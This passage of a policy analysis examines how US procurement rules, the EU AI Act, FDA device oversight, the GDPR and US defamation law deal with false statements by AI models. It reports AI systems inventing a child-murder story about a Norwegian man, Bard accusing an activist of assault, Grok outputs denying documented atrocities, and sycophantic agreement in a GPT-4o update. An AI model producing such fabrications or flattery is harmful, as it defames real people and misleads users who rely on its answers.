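The dispute over Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, tested whether the government would enforce its own rule. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation warned the budget office that Grok was neither objective nor neutral. Its examples included outputs that claimed a "white genocide" in South Africa and cast doubt on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. According to Hickok, as of March 2026 the government had taken no action and was expanding its use of Grok, even though a White House official had told senators that the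 consequences of selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh".

Agencies only have to add the principles to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending those contracts. xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025, before M-26-04 appeared. But the difficulty can't have been a lack of agreed facts, since the Holocaust is among the best documented events in history. A buyer that won't act on a complaint about the Holocaust is unlikely to act on one about a wrong date in a summary.

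The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a standard clause based on the same principles, and contractors had a different worry about it. The March 2026 draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance, while the June draft required them to ensure it, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for another company's model. An industry coalition added that such contractors cannot guarantee a model's neutrality. They had a point, because a reseller can choose a model and change its settings but cannot retrain it.

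The final clause took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that it requires "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to answer factual questions accurately. The June draft, like China's first draft in 2023, had demanded something no seller of a language model could deliver.

The GSA clause gives the government a stronger way to check. The government may run automated tests of a model's truthfulness, bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and it may suspend use of the model at any time. Contractors must also report, within seven days, any change that makes answers materially less truthful. They have 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause itself, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A week could still be too long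 for an agency that makes hundreds of decisions a day, and a contractor can report a decline only if it tests for one.

Government testing stops vendors from grading themselves, but the officials who define truthfulness work for an administration with political interests. A contractor that could lose its business at any time has a reason to give answers those officials will like. China's use of "mainstream perception" as a measure of accuracy carries a similar risk, although the American rules cover only what the government buys, not what the public may read.

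Most of this risk is avoidable. Few questions that a benefits clerk or an engineer asks a chatbot are politically contested, and M-26-04 notes that truthfulness will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool for summarising cyberattacks. The GSA could publish the questions from old tests, with the accepted answers and their sources, so that outsiders could see whether the GSA had measured accuracy or agreement with the government.

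### Labels for artificial content in the EU

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026 (Morgan Lewis, *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules*, 2026), requires notices that are much simpler to check. Providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated content so that software can detect it. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. They must also inform people exposed to emotion recognition or to systems that sort people by biometric traits.

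The notices must be clear and appear by the time someone first encounters the system or content, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Lawmakers delayed only the marking duty for systems already on the market before August. SAIG says that delay ends on 2 December 2026.

None of these notices concerns accuracy. Suppose a health website publishes two AI-generated articles, one with the right dose of a drug and one with a dose ten times too high. Both carry the same label. If an editor reviews the articles and the publisher takes responsibility for them, they need no visible label, even if the editor missed the error.

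SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026) describes the aim of the obligations as helping people recognise AI and reducing the risk of deception and manipulation. They were not meant to ensure accuracy. Knowing that a fake video of a politician is artificial may be all a viewer needs, but knowing that an answer is AI-generated is little help to someone who asked a chatbot about a medicine.

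The first sentence of DeepSeek's Italian banner tells users that AI generated the content, which is the kind of information Article 50 requires. But the warning that answers may contain inaccuracies came from Italian consumer law. This does not settle whether such a warning also protects a company in court.

### Verdicts

| Duty | Verdict on a false answer |
|---|---|
| Explain advertised error rates (Texas) | Limits the harm, if hospitals adjust how carefully they check |
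| Display a permanent warning (Italy) | Limits the harm, slightly |
| Reduce hallucinations (DeepSeek's commitment) | Acts on the cause, if DeepSeek does more than before; otherwise only creates a record |
| Supply the minimum documents (M-26-04) | Only creates a record |
| Make reasonable efforts to give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty (GSA clause) | Acts on the cause, if the government tests for both and the contractor can change the model or its settings |
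| Report a decline in truthfulness within seven days (GSA clause) | Limits the harm, if the contractor detects the decline |
| Disclose that content is artificial (Article 50) | Limits the harm, slightly, when people did not already know |

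## US rules for medical devices: planned changes and monitoring in use

US medical device law starts to apply before a product goes on sale, whereas consumer law and purchasing contracts mostly deal with AI products already on sale. For much of the software that helps diagnose or treat disease, the maker needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. The maker generally needs a further authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

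Generative AI does not fit well into this system. By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. The FDA's way of handling changes is still worth studying because, unlike most AI rules, it deals with the risk that a model passes its tests and then gets worse with the next update.

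### Approving changes in advance

The FDA wants to supervise AI software from its design until people stop using it. In January 2025 it published 67 pages of draft guidance on this approach, as Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the draft recommends that makers submit performance evidence and a risk management plan, and explain the software's limits to users. In early 2026 the FDA still had the final version on its lower-priority "B-list", and it does not appear to have finalized the draft since.

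The rules on planned changes are further along. Under a predetermined change control plan, a maker describes future changes when it first applies to sell the device, and the FDA reviews them together with the device. The FDA authorised the first such plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which recommends three parts:

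- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each one
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

A maker that follows its plan can release the planned changes without a new submission. It needs one if it departs from the plan or wants to change something else, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. The planned changes must also stay within the device's intended use, according to Healthcare Dive.

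An earlier edition of the guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), states that test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from several other sites. Otherwise, a model could do well by learning patterns specific to one hospital. Many makers get clearance by showing that their device is equivalent to one already on the market. Under the same guidance, if the older device has a change plan, the maker must guard against gradual decline by comparing the new device with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not a later and possibly worse one.

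Makers of X-ray software already use these plans. Hall's *FDA Clears Emerging AI-Powered CXR Software from Qure.ai* (2026) describes a program that the FDA cleared with such a plan in February 2026. The program helps doctors find abnormalities on chest X-rays but does not write reports.

### A plan for software that drafts reports

Imagine that the FDA has authorised a tool that does write them. It examines a chest X-ray and the patient's earlier reports and drafts a new report, which a radiologist edits and signs. In the authorised version, 3% of drafts contain an invented finding, such as a fracture that isn't there. The company's plan might look like this:

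| Change | Does the plan allow it? | What the company must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on images from new X-ray machines | Yes | Pass the full test, with separate results for the new machines |
| Reword the model's standing instructions | Yes | Pass the full test |
| Add a program that flags statements the image or earlier reports don't support | Yes | Pass the full test, and show that it rarely flags true statements |
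| Draft reports on CT scans | No | Make a new submission |
| Send reports without a radiologist's signature | No | Make a new submission |

For the full test, the company runs the new version on 2,000 X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data, and radiologists check every draft. The version passes if at most 65 drafts contain an invented finding, which would show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 4%. A version exactly as good as the original would average about 60 such drafts and pass roughly three times in four. Testing more X-rays would make a good version more likely to pass, but the company would have to pay for the extra checking.

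The 4% limit has to stay fixed. If the plan allowed each version to be one percentage point worse than the last, five updates could raise the rate from 3% to 8% without failing a test. The plan also needs a separate limit for missed findings.

Setting the limits in advance prevents the company from explaining away a bad result. OpenAI had no such limits for flattery when it released its GPT-4o update.

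The protocol should also cover how the company releases updates. In this plan, the company keeps the previous version ready and restores it if even one report contains another patient's findings. The company also restores it if a second radiologist, who reviews 1,000 randomly chosen drafts each month, finds invented findings in more than 45 of them. If the true rate of invented findings is still 3%, the count will exceed 45 by chance in fewer than one month in a hundred. If the rate has doubled to 6%, the count will exceed 45 about 97% of the time.

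But a monthly check can be slow to catch a problem. If the tool drafts 40,000 reports a month, a rise in the share of faulty drafts from 3% to 6% means 1,200 more of them in the first month. The company could also track daily how often radiologists delete a finding from a draft, but fewer deletions might only mean that radiologists were checking less carefully.

### When another company updates the model

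The plan assumes that the company decides when its model changes. Many companies will instead build on a large developer's model and reach it over the internet. As with the benefits assistant, the developer may replace the model with one that does the job worse.

This causes problems for every part of the plan, because the company can't describe a change it doesn't know about, test it before release or restore a version that only the developer holds. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes a similar problem with change plans in general, which require makers to specify changes in advance even though generative systems can change in ways that are hard to predict.

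A contract that guarantees notice and continued access to the old version would solve part of the problem. Checking 2,000 drafts at five minutes each takes about 167 hours, roughly a month's work for one radiologist. With two weeks' notice, the company would need at least two radiologists available at the same time. The company could also run its own copy of a model with downloadable weights, which would change only when the company changed it, though this model might be weaker.

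In an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA also raised the possibility that a model's developer could voluntarily send it a confidential "master file". According to Hall Render, the file might describe the origin of the training data, known failures, results on medical tests and commitments about updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their own applications, with the developer's permission. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compared the arrangement to a capsule manufacturer giving its recipe to the FDA but not to the drug companies that buy the capsules.

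A weakness of the idea is that only the FDA might learn from the master file how the model fails. A company that builds a reporting tool needs this information to add the right checks, whereas a drug company can manage without knowing a capsule's recipe, which rarely changes. The EU's rules for high-risk systems are better on this point, since they will require the model's developer to help the company directly. Developers with little medical business may also see no reason to submit a file.

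The FDA would still hold the device's maker responsible for the finished product. This seems right, because even an excellent general model can fail when a company gives it poor instructions or the wrong patient's history. But the maker would also be responsible for changes it may not control.

### Why no generative device has been authorised

So far, the FDA has distinguished between software that finds abnormalities and software that writes about them. Hall (2026) reported in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* that in September 2026 the agency cleared software that marks abnormalities on chest X-rays. The software is derived from a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. A program that writes freely can make a false statement about almost anything, whereas one that checks for a fixed list of conditions has a limited number of possible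 outputs.

Several report-drafting tools have "breakthrough" status, which the FDA grants to promising devices. This status doesn't permit a company to sell them. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company announcement from late November, describes one that remains available only for research. In a pilot study, its drafts reduced reporting time by 49% and contained, on average, 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. Both results are encouraging, but neither measures how often the drafts report something that isn't there.

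According to a June report reproduced in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026), radiology practices were already using unauthorised drafting tools on patients' X-rays in studies approved by ethics boards.

The FDA has twice asked its outside advisers about generative AI. In November 2024 they discussed how it might affect the safety and effectiveness of devices. A second meeting, in November 2025, was about mental health. According to Mondaq, experts at that meeting wanted a clearer distinction between devices people buy for themselves and devices clinicians prescribe, and between medical devices and wellness products. William Agnew, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

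The August 2026 discussion paper sets no requirements, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. One of the paper's main ideas is to examine a device somewhat as medical schools examine doctors. The maker would first test the finished device on a set of benchmark cases, then confirm the results in conditions close to practice. One option is "shadow deployment", in which the device works on live cases without affecting anyone's care. For example, a drafting tool could spend a month writing reports that nobody uses, and the company could compare them with the reports that radiologists signed.

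The paper also raises the question of whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. There is a good statistical reason to consider this. If none of the 2,000 test drafts contains another patient's findings, the true rate of this error could still be as high as about 1.5 in 1,000. At 40,000 reports a month, that would mean 60 such errors a month. Only a much larger test or monitoring in use could rule out a rate that high.

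Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will make this trade, because it has been reluctant to do so for other devices, though it has said it might. She adds that some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. Her more basic criticism is that the paper doesn't explain how a maker should set its pass marks. The company in the example couldn't use it to choose between a limit of 4% and one of 1%. A reasonable starting point would be to have radiologists write reports on the same X-rays unaided and count their errors in the same way.

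The FDA is already running a pilot, called TEMPO, that exempts some digital health devices from premarket authorisation while their makers collect data. According to MedTech Dive, one participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. The pilot could produce useful evidence, but the first patients will use these products before the FDA has judged whether they work.

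### Measuring invented medical facts

A pass mark also needs a test that measures the right thing. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) used an existing benchmark, Med-HALT, which has three tests of reasoning and four of memory. The reasoning tests include made-up medical questions and multiple-choice questions whose correct answer is "none of the above". The memory tests include giving the model a research article's summary and asking for the article's web address.

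The researchers tested general models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek alongside smaller models trained for medicine. They asked each question in five ways: alone, with instructions to be accurate, with a request to think step by step, with passages from a medical database, and with internet search. Gemini 2.0 Thinking did best, especially with search. Asking models to think step by step helped fairly consistently. The database passages could fail to help when a model did not reconcile them with what it had already learned.

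The general models clearly beat the medical ones. The best general models scored between 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale that measures how similar an answer is to the correct answer and to the question, while the medical models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The medical models were built on older and weaker base models, so this result doesn't show that medical training is useless. The scale is also rather crude. Half of it measures how closely an answer resembles the question, so a model could gain points by repeating the question.

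The main score has a more serious flaw. A correct answer earns 1 point and any other answer loses 0.25. For a model that answers a share p of the questions correctly, the average score is:

p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = 1.25p − 0.25

A model that gets 80% right therefore scores 0.75. But the published formula also deducts 0.25 points for "I don't know", so a model never scores worse by guessing. A benchmark intended to detect hallucination has the same fault that Kalai and colleagues found in most others.

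The memory tests also have little to do with patient care, since the address of an article is an arbitrary fact, like a birthday, that a doctor can look up. Another part of the study would be a better basis for an FDA test. Kim and colleagues gave models case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and asked them to put events in order, interpret laboratory results and predict the diagnosis. Doctors then marked each false statement and rated its potential harm from none to catastrophic. In one case, a model had wrongly reported an irregular pulse among a patient's emergency findings. Such an error could change treatment, and a multiple-choice test would probably not reveal it.

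All the models in the study date from early 2025 or before, so its scores are weak evidence of how often current models make such errors. Its review of possible remedies is still useful. In one method, a model identifies the organs in a scan, then looks for abnormalities, and then writes a conclusion. The method's developers reported 38% fewer catastrophic hallucinations than with ordinary report generation. In the invented plan, the company could adopt a method like this as a change to its instructions if the new version passed the test.

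### What the FDA does not review

Some medical software falls outside the device rules. The FDA updated its guidance on decision-support software for health professionals in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA considers whether the software supports a professional's judgement instead of replacing or directing it, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

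These are sensible questions for a program that suggests a drug and shows the relevant page of a guideline. A chatbot is harder to classify because it can begin with general information and become more directive as the conversation goes on. Letting a doctor review the basis for an answer also prevents harm only if the doctor reviews it. If a model invents what a guideline recommends and links to the real document, a doctor in a hurry may take the link as proof.

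Companies have a reason to keep their products outside FDA regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a medical device lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by doing administrative work. She said the FDA had loosened some restrictions on which wellness products are exempt but had not changed how it regulates software that counts as a device.

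General chatbots are a much larger gap in FDA oversight. Suppose a patient receives a report that mentions a small nodule in her lung. The tool that drafted the report would need FDA authorisation, and a radiologist would have checked the draft. The patient then pastes the report into a general chatbot, which wrongly tells her that she doesn't need the follow-up scan. The FDA does not currently review the chatbot's answer, and the patient is far less able than the radiologist to spot the mistake. The discussion paper asks whether devices for patients carry greater risks for this reason.

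As in the EU, the legal distinction depends largely on a product's intended use, and a chatbot's developer can say that its product is intended for general use. The FDA could, however, treat medical answers as a separate function and require tests of that function alone. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots, including those not marketed for health. Until that happens, someone harmed by a chatbot's bad medical advice may have to rely on a lawsuit.

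### Could other regulators copy it?

The change plan is arguably the closest thing to a working system for overseeing how companies tune AI models. The maker commits to a test and a pass mark before it knows the result, an outside agency reviews both, and a change that departs from the plan needs new permission. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI mainly require documents about training. China sets pass marks, but mostly for prohibited content.

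The usual objection to the US process is that it is burdensome. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports on a petition that makes this objection and calls the process poorly suited to fast-changing AI. The petition claims that manufacturers often offer Americans only part of a product to get it cleared, and it asks the FDA to exempt radiology tools from premarket notification.

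If a radiologist's time costs $250 an hour, each update test in the invented plan would cost about $42,000 and each monthly check about $21,000. The monthly check would add about 50 cents per report for a tool that drafts 40,000 reports a month, but more than $10 per report for a start-up's tool that drafts 2,000. A regulator could reduce this disadvantage by letting small companies share test data and independent reviewers. One question in the discussion paper is whether qualified third parties could run some of the tests.

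There is also a dispute over who should be responsible for testing and monitoring these devices. The FDA received more than 500 comments on its paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, because developers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. The groups are right about most testing before sale, but some monitoring has to happen in hospitals, because only a hospital can see that its radiologists have begun to sign drafts without reading them.

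The FDA has not yet used the system on a generative device, which is the strongest reason for caution. Its experience is with software that does a narrow task, where a correct output is fairly easy to define. A regulator of general chatbots could still apply the central idea to a few common uses, such as questions about medicines, and require the developer to pass the same fixed test after every update. The regulator would need to keep some of the test questions secret.

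### Verdicts

The first three verdicts assume that the FDA authorises a drafting tool like the one in the example.

| Rule or proposal | Verdict on a false medical statement |
|---|---|
| FDA review before sale | Acts on the cause, if the tests count invented findings |
| Test each planned change against a fixed limit | Acts on the cause, if the maker controls when the model changes |
| Monitor the device and restore the old version after a bad result | Acts on the cause of later errors |
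| January 2025 draft guidance | Does not apply as a duty, because it is not binding |
| Voluntary master file on another company's model | Only creates a record, unless the FDA uses it to demand better safeguards |
| All of these, for a general chatbot | Does not apply |

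## False statements about named people: correction and defamation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person, whatever the product is for, and gives people a right to have false information about them corrected. The FDA's device rules, by contrast, don't cover a general chatbot if its developer doesn't intend it for medical use. In the United States, people can sue for defamation over false statements that damage their reputation.

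Correction and defamation laws are harder to apply to a language model than to a newspaper or a customer file, because a developer can't look up the false statement inside the model and change it.

### A wrong birthday and an invented murder

ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date of birth for Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer known for his legal fights with Meta. In April 2024 noyb, the privacy group he founded, complained to Austria's data protection authority. The complaint didn't name him, but he confirmed to Fortune (2024) that it was about him. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying it couldn't. It could block the date when a question contained his name, but only by blocking all other information about him. OpenAI also didn't disclose what data it held on him or where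 the data came from.

In the second, far more serious case, a man from Trondheim who had never been in the public eye asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third and had been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The crimes were invented, but he does have three sons, and ChatGPT named his home town correctly. The age gap between the boys was also close to the real one, according to the complaint that noyb (2025) filed with Norway's authority. When he contacted OpenAI, he got a standard reply. Davies (2025), in *OpenAI faces European privacy complaint*, reported that OpenAI responded publicly that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, which it had since improved with online search.

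Both complaints rely on the GDPR's accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d), which requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Whoever controls the processing must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, taking into account the purpose of the processing. Individuals can also demand correction under Article 16, erasure under Article 17, and a copy of their data with information on its sources under Article 15. In the Norwegian case, noyb suggested a fine and asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the murder story and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about the man.

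Neither case has produced a decision. The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the Austrian authority first tried to arrange a settlement over the birthday, then concluded in September 2024 that it could not decide the case alone. Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the case to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. In October 2026, noyb's case list, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed the case as pending.

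In the Norwegian case, noyb tried to avoid the same route by arguing that OpenAI's Dublin office consisted mostly of sales staff and made no real decisions about the model, and that Norway could therefore act by itself. The Irish commission had nevertheless become the lead authority by June 2025, and noyb still listed the case as pending in late November 2026.

OpenAI has replaced the models behind ChatGPT several times since the first complaint, so an order to fix the 2024 model would achieve little now. To be useful, an order would have to cover whatever model the service runs on.

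### No record to correct

A company can correct a wrong birthday in its customer database by editing the entry. A language model has no entry for Schrems's birthday to edit, because no single parameter holds it. The model has billions of parameters, and each can affect answers on many unrelated subjects.

A model guesses when a fact is rarely mentioned in its training data, so it may not have learned any particular wrong date. Suppose it gives a person's true birthday, 4 May, a probability of 2% and spreads the other 98% over the rest of the year. Five users who ask could get five different wrong dates. If the developer blocked "12 June", the model could still answer "9 August" the next time. The developer has to shift probability from all the wrong dates to either the right date or "I don't know".

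Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* distinguishes hallucinations, which are new content, from reproductions of incorrect training data. The murder story was probably a hallucination. If so, OpenAI might have found no article about the killings to delete, even if it had searched its entire training set.

### Ways to stop a false statement

| Method | What the developer changes | What happens to the false association |
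|---|---|---|
| Output filter | A program that checks answers before users see them | Hidden |
| Retrieval | The documents the model has in front of it | Overridden while the search works, but otherwise unchanged |
| Editing the model | A small set of parameters | Changed for some questions, perhaps not for others |
| Removing learned data | Many parameters, through further training | Weakened, though it may come back |
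| Retraining without certain data | All parameters | Gone if it came from that data, but the model may invent a new one |

A filter is quick and inexpensive to add. The crudest kind blocks a name, which affects everyone who shares it. For a public figure like Schrems, it would hide his court cases along with his birthday. A filter that blocks the name only when it appears near "murder" would miss "killed his children" or the same story in another language. A better filter would use a second model to check each answer and remove only the false claim. That should be possible for a birthday, so OpenAI's 2024 claim that it could only leave the error or block everything no longer looks convincing.

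Retrieval seems to have worked for the Norwegian, since noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that ChatGPT stopped calling him a murderer once it began searching the web for people users asked about. But a search for someone with no public profile may find nothing, and the model may then generate unsupported claims again. The search may also return accurate pages about a real murderer with the same name and lead the model to accuse the wrong person.

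Editing comes closer to what the law calls correction. The developer looks for the parameters that most affect an answer and adjusts them until the model gives the right one. An edit that fixes "When was he born?" may not fix "How old is he?" or "Who was born on 4 May?", because the model doesn't necessarily use the same parameters for all three answers. Thousands of edits could also interfere with each other. Kaplan and colleagues' experiments showed that fine-tuning, which noyb requested, carries a similar risk.

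Removing learned data, often called unlearning, usually means training the model further so that it is less likely to produce certain information. Later training or an unusual question can bring the information back. Unlearning is also a poor remedy for an invented story. If the developer removed details of the man's home town and children, the model would have even less information about him and might make up more, unless it also learned to abstain.

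noyb objects that hiding a false statement isn't enough, because the GDPR applies to data inside a company as much as to data the company shares. It argues that only retraining the whole model would make sure that the error is gone. This is persuasive for a bank that keeps a false criminal record on file and merely stops showing it to customers, since the bank's staff could still act on it. It is less persuasive for a model, in which the falsehood may exist only as a tendency to produce certain words when someone asks. What the man mostly needs is for nobody to receive the story.

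A regulator could check that from outside by asking the chatbot about him in 1,000 different ways, in several languages, with search switched on and off. If the story never appeared, the rate for such questions would probably be below 3 in 1,000. The regulator would also have to count other false stories, because an order covering only the murder story would not protect him from a false claim that he robbed a bank.

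### What regulators expect

National data protection authorities set up a joint taskforce on ChatGPT in 2023 through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates them. In its May 2024 report, the taskforce found that OpenAI's warnings to users help people interpret the answers but "are not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024).

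The report is less clear about what would be sufficient. According to the law firm William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, the taskforce accepted that the purpose of OpenAI's processing is to train a model, not to provide accurate information, but it also recognised that users are likely to take the answers as fact. It wanted users to be told explicitly that the text may be "biased or made up", according to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. It also noted that OpenAI suggests erasure when correction isn't technically feasible. Erasure may suit a private person who would prefer that ChatGPT said nothing about him, but it is much less useful to someone like a doctor or a candidate for office, who wants the chatbot to give the right facts.

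Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives more weight to what a model is used for. According to its *Generative AI third call for evidence*, a tool that suggests plots to game designers may attach invented facts to real people, but a tool that summarises customers' complaints has to get the customer's details right. The more people rely on a model for information, the more accurate it has to be. If a model isn't accurate enough for a particular purpose, the ICO expects its developer to prevent that use, for example through contracts with deployers or by monitoring how customers use the model.

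This rule is sensible for specialised tools. It is harder to apply to a general chatbot, because the same user may ask for a ghost story and then for a neighbour's background. If developers could choose the purpose, they could easily avoid responsibility by declaring that their chatbots only produce likely text. The ICO's test mostly prevents this because it depends on how people actually use the model, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots to look things up.

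The ICO kept this position after consulting on it, but its *Accuracy of training data and model outputs* records respondents' concerns. Developers argued that deployers and users are chiefly responsible for accuracy because they decide the purpose. Some respondents, including a large developer, said it was impossible to verify all the personal data in a training set. One law firm worried that developers would spend less on making models accurate if disclaimers were enough to comply. The ICO conceded that accurate training data will not stop hallucination, though it can "constrain the margin of error".

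The latest European text, the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), is also about training data. The EDPB consulted on it until 30 October 2026. According to the law firm Revera's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI*, developers should prefer reliable sources, record when they collected the data and validate it before training. The duty of accuracy would extend to personal data in the trained model's answers.

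Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) points out that the draft (EDPB, 2026) acknowledges that developers can't easily make a model unlearn something, but does not always adjust its requirements to match. The draft also favours measures that stop models from memorising and repeating personal data. These measures protect privacy, but they leave a model with less information to draw on when someone asks about a private person, so it could make more false statements about that person unless the developer also trains it to abstain.

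Other authorities give more detail about methods. According to Li and colleagues, Sweden's authority treats the accuracy principle as a tool against hallucination and recommends retrieval, confidence thresholds and human review. All three affect what the user receives, which is more promising than trying to verify trillions of words of training data.

The duty also applies to organisations that had no part in training the model. In guidance for the EU's own institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) describes one institution that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model and a second that buys the tool for its own hiring. The buyer is responsible for its own use of applicants' data. If the tool invented a dismissal in someone's work history, the buyer would have to correct its file, but it couldn't change the model that produced the error.

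### Is a probable word a claim about a person?

Before any of these duties apply, the false statement has to count as personal data, and lawyers disagree about whether it does.

One objection is that a model's answer is a statistical product and not a report about anyone, because the model calculates which words are likely to come next. Hamburg's data protection authority took a narrower position in July 2024. It argued that a language model itself contains no personal data, but that the GDPR applies to what a chatbot built on the model tells people. On this view, the model holds nothing to correct, and a developer could meet its duty by filtering the output.

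The EDPB is stricter about the model. According to the EDPS's summary of the EDPB's December 2024 opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting a person's data from it and the likelihood of such data appearing in its answers are both insignificant. This must be true for every person in the training data, so a model that regularly revealed one person's address would fail even if it protected everyone else.

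If the argument from probability held for outputs, even a correct birthday wouldn't be a claim about Schrems, because a model produces it in the same way as a wrong one. A clerk who guesses the missing answers on a form still makes statements about the applicant. It would also be odd to exempt a statement from the accuracy principle because it was completely false.

Jansen says it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. Suppose a user asks for a short crime story set in Trondheim, and the model happens to give the killer a real man's name. Few readers would think they had learned anything about him. If the user asks who the man is and gets the same story, it looks like biography, and the correct details about his home town and sons make it more believable. This test fits the ICO's distinction between inspiration and information, but it leaves some awkward cases. People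 in the creative industries told the ICO that even openly creative uses can misrepresent them, and a user can copy a fictional passage into a post that no longer looks fictional.

### Defamation and notice in the United States

Under US defamation law, a developer's liability depends on its fault as well as on the statement. A private person generally has to prove at least negligence, which is a lack of reasonable care. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. It is hard to determine what a developer knew about a statement that no employee wrote or read.

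Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025, alleging that its chatbot Bard, a predecessor of Gemini, had falsely accused him of sexual assault, linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and offered arguments for executing him. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), she called it "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided the motion mainly on ordinary precedents. The ruling allows Starbuck to seek evidence but does not establish that Google defamed him. He had earlier sued Meta, whose chatbot had falsely placed him at the attack on the US Capitol, and later dropped that case.

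Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model, and he says he learned this from the chatbot, Bard. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, describes this as a theory for proving actual malice. The judge called the theory "sensational" but would not rule it out before either side had gathered evidence. Bard's statements are very weak evidence for it, because Starbuck has to argue that Bard was right about its own programming even though it was wrong about his life. A chatbot that produces false claims about crimes can just as easily produce false claims about how it was built. Models also tend to agree with users who suggest an answer. Google's training records, test results and complaint logs would be far better evidence, and the ruling makes him more likely to see some of them.

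The complaint logs could matter most, because notice of an error changes what a company knows. Suppose a chatbot tells an employer on 1 March that a well-known architect took bribes. The developer has never heard of her, so she would struggle to prove actual malice. On 10 March she sends the developer the chatbot's answer and court records that clear her. If the chatbot repeats the claim on 20 March, the developer can no longer say it had no reason to doubt the claim, so her case over the second statement is much stronger. A private person would also gain from giving notice, since ignoring a well-documented complaint is good evidence of negligence.

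Knowing that chatbots make mistakes does not give a developer notice that this claim about this architect is false. Her letter about the bribery claim would hardly cover a later answer that she had plagiarised a design. A complaint also doesn't prove that a statement is false, because people complain about embarrassing truths too. If a developer blocked everything on request, corrupt officials could hide true accusations against them, so it has to look at the evidence.

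A warning that answers may be wrong could also help a developer in a defamation case, because the developer can argue that a reasonable reader wouldn't take the statement as fact. This is plausible if the user has just watched the chatbot contradict itself, but less so if an employer receives a polished biography with dates and a prison sentence. The argument is weaker still in data protection law, because the duty is to keep the data accurate and a warning doesn't correct it.

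### Would developers stop answering questions about little-known people?

A duty to correct individual statements probably wouldn't push developers toward abstention by itself, because filtering is cheaper. Liability for damage could.

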